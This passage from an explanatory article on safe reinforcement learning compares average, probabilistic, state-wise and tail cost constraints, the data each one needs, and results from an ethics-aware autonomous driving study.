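The two sides are equal for the steady policy, but for the erratic policy the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 1. To use this inequality to guarantee that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, the designer would have to limit the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. The erratic policy's average is 100 times that limit, even though exactly 1% of its episodes contain a violation.

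*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this conversion into the cost. In an episode of 200 steps with a permitted violation probability of 1%, a safe step has a cost of −0.00005 and an unsafe one a cost of 0.99995. If costs are undiscounted, keeping the average total cost at or below zero guarantees that the policy stays within the probability limit. With discounting, the policy can slightly exceed that limit unless the designer tightens the constraint. The two formulations are not equivalent, because a policy can meet the probability limit while its average total cost is above zero.

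### Setting a limit at every step

A state-wise constraint drops the total altogether. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced earlier for its separate multipliers, writes it as

h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every step t,

where h is positive in unsafe states. If the hazard zone is unsafe, the steady and erratic policies both fail. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts this form because a limit on cumulative cost covers all starting states and episodes together, so even its best policy can break the rule in some of them.

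A state-wise constraint that allows some cost can still fail to distinguish the two policies. If the limit is 1 per step, both policies satisfy it, because neither has a higher cost at any step. A policy that incurred the whole cost of 100 in one crash would violate it.

A strict enough state-wise limit also guarantees that the cumulative limit is met. If no step has a cost above m, the discounted total is at most m/(1 − γ). *MDPO* (2026) uses this bound to derive a sufficient condition for meeting the cumulative limit, which is that the limit on an episode's highest cost is at most 1 − γ times the cumulative limit. With γ at 0.99 and a cumulative limit of 10, the state-wise limit would have to be at most 0.1 to satisfy this condition.

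Wachi and colleagues also prove that limiting the total cost of every episode is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to the remaining budget. If the budget is 5 and the agent has used 3, the next step can cost at most 2. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a trained policy. Its method calculates a cost threshold for the next action from the remaining budget, the time left and the context, and changes any action whose cost would exceed it.

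### The price of a stricter limit

At the fork, a stricter limit allows the robot fewer trips on the short route. In the table, cost is again the number of steps near the hazard, ℓ is 1, and the permitted probability and the tail size are both 10%.

| Limit | Share of short trips | Return | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 20% | 8.40 | 0.4% |
| Cost above 1 in at most 10% of trips | 10% | 8.20 | 0.2% |
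| Average of the worst 10% at most 1 | 2% | 8.04 | 0.04% |
| Cantelli condition at 10% | 0.4% | 8.01 | 0.009% |
| No step near the hazard | 0% | 8.00 | 0% |

To limit the severity of collisions as well, the designer would have to include it in the cost.

A limit can also be so strict that no policy satisfies it. If the long route also passed a hazard for a single step, no route would meet the last requirement, and the robot could not do the job unless the designer relaxed the rule. Tangri and Calliess note that in some settings no policy satisfies the Cantelli condition, even though at least one meets the probability limit.

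Tail limits also need more data, for the same reason that rare penalties do. Tangri and Calliess compared how the error of each estimate grows as violations become rarer. With N episodes, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of its true value, is roughly proportional to

- 1/(pN) for a probability limit, where p is the current probability of a violation
- 1/(εN) for CVaR, where ε is the size of the tail
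- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition, where f is the probability that an episode has any cost at all.

In a batch of 1,000 episodes, a CVaR limit on the worst 2% uses information from only 20 of them. The Cantelli condition uses all 1,000 if every episode has some cost, but the erratic policy has a cost in only about 10 episodes. The Cantelli condition therefore loses its advantage when costs are sparse, as collision costs usually are.

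*BCPPO* (2026) addresses the lack of data by training several cost critics and adding a penalty where their predictions disagree, while keeping the ordinary limit on average cost. Disagreement can indicate that the critics were trained on too little data from a situation, but BCPPO does not estimate the probability of a disaster there.

Sparse feedback slowed reinforcement learning in experiments by Schmid and colleagues. The agent found out whether it had succeeded only at the end of a run, and training took between 91 and 132 minutes on a small two-dimensional problem. On the map with a narrow gap, the agent never learned to use the shortcut.

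### Rare risks in city traffic

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), an earlier version of *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, includes severity in the cost and puts an ordinary limit on the discounted total. A simulated car chooses a speed, a position across the road and a planning time of up to 2 seconds. For each nearby road user, the system multiplies the estimated probability of a collision by the estimated harm, and takes the highest value along the planned path as that road user's risk. The cost combines the average of these risks, how unequally they fall on different people, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability.

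This cost was close to zero for most of training, with occasional spikes. The algorithm therefore replayed stored steps more often if the reward or cost critic had made the largest errors on them. It trained for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenarios from Waymo recordings. Li and Okhrin then tested it on 75 other scenarios, using cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. The table shows the average estimated risk to other road users. The two versions without a limit have only one result each.

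| Version | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Risk cost in the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Limit, ordinary replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Limit, prioritised replay | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

A cost limit can only work if the algorithm learns which actions lead to the rare spikes in cost. With ordinary replay, tightening the limit slightly increased the risk, and the strictest limit did no better than putting the same cost in the reward. With prioritised replay, a stricter limit reduced the risk.

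Li and Okhrin also looked for the most dangerous moments, when another vehicle was less than 2 seconds from a collision and the risk to others was above 0.25. The car trained without a risk cost had the most of these, and the full system had only three isolated ones. In one left turn, the car without a risk cost came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, with a risk of 0.7. It did not crash, so a one-off collision penalty would have been zero on that trip.

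These results support the cost and the replay method more than they support the limit. They also measure risk with the same formulas the system used in training, so they don't show how many collisions the system would prevent.

### Safe after training or safe while learning?

A policy can meet every requirement in its final test even if its training was dangerous. WCSAC's final policy on Circle2D had almost no cost, but its longest violations late in training had lasted about half an episode. This matters mainly when a robot learns among people rather than in a simulator.

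Wachi and colleagues record whether each published algorithm guarantees safety during training, after it, or both. Methods that limit cumulative cost are usually designed to be safe only after training. Many of them, including PPO-Lagrangian, have no guarantee listed for either stage, and CPO's bound is too loose to ensure safety. Methods that limit cost at every step are typically designed to be safe in both stages. Training on recorded data avoids unsafe actions during training, because the agent does not act until training is over.

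Even a guarantee of safety during learning may apply only to averages. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts learning as safe if every policy the agent tries has an expected cost within the limit, and proves that this holds with high probability. If all those policies behaved like the erratic one, training would meet this definition and still include about 100 disasters in 10,000 episodes.
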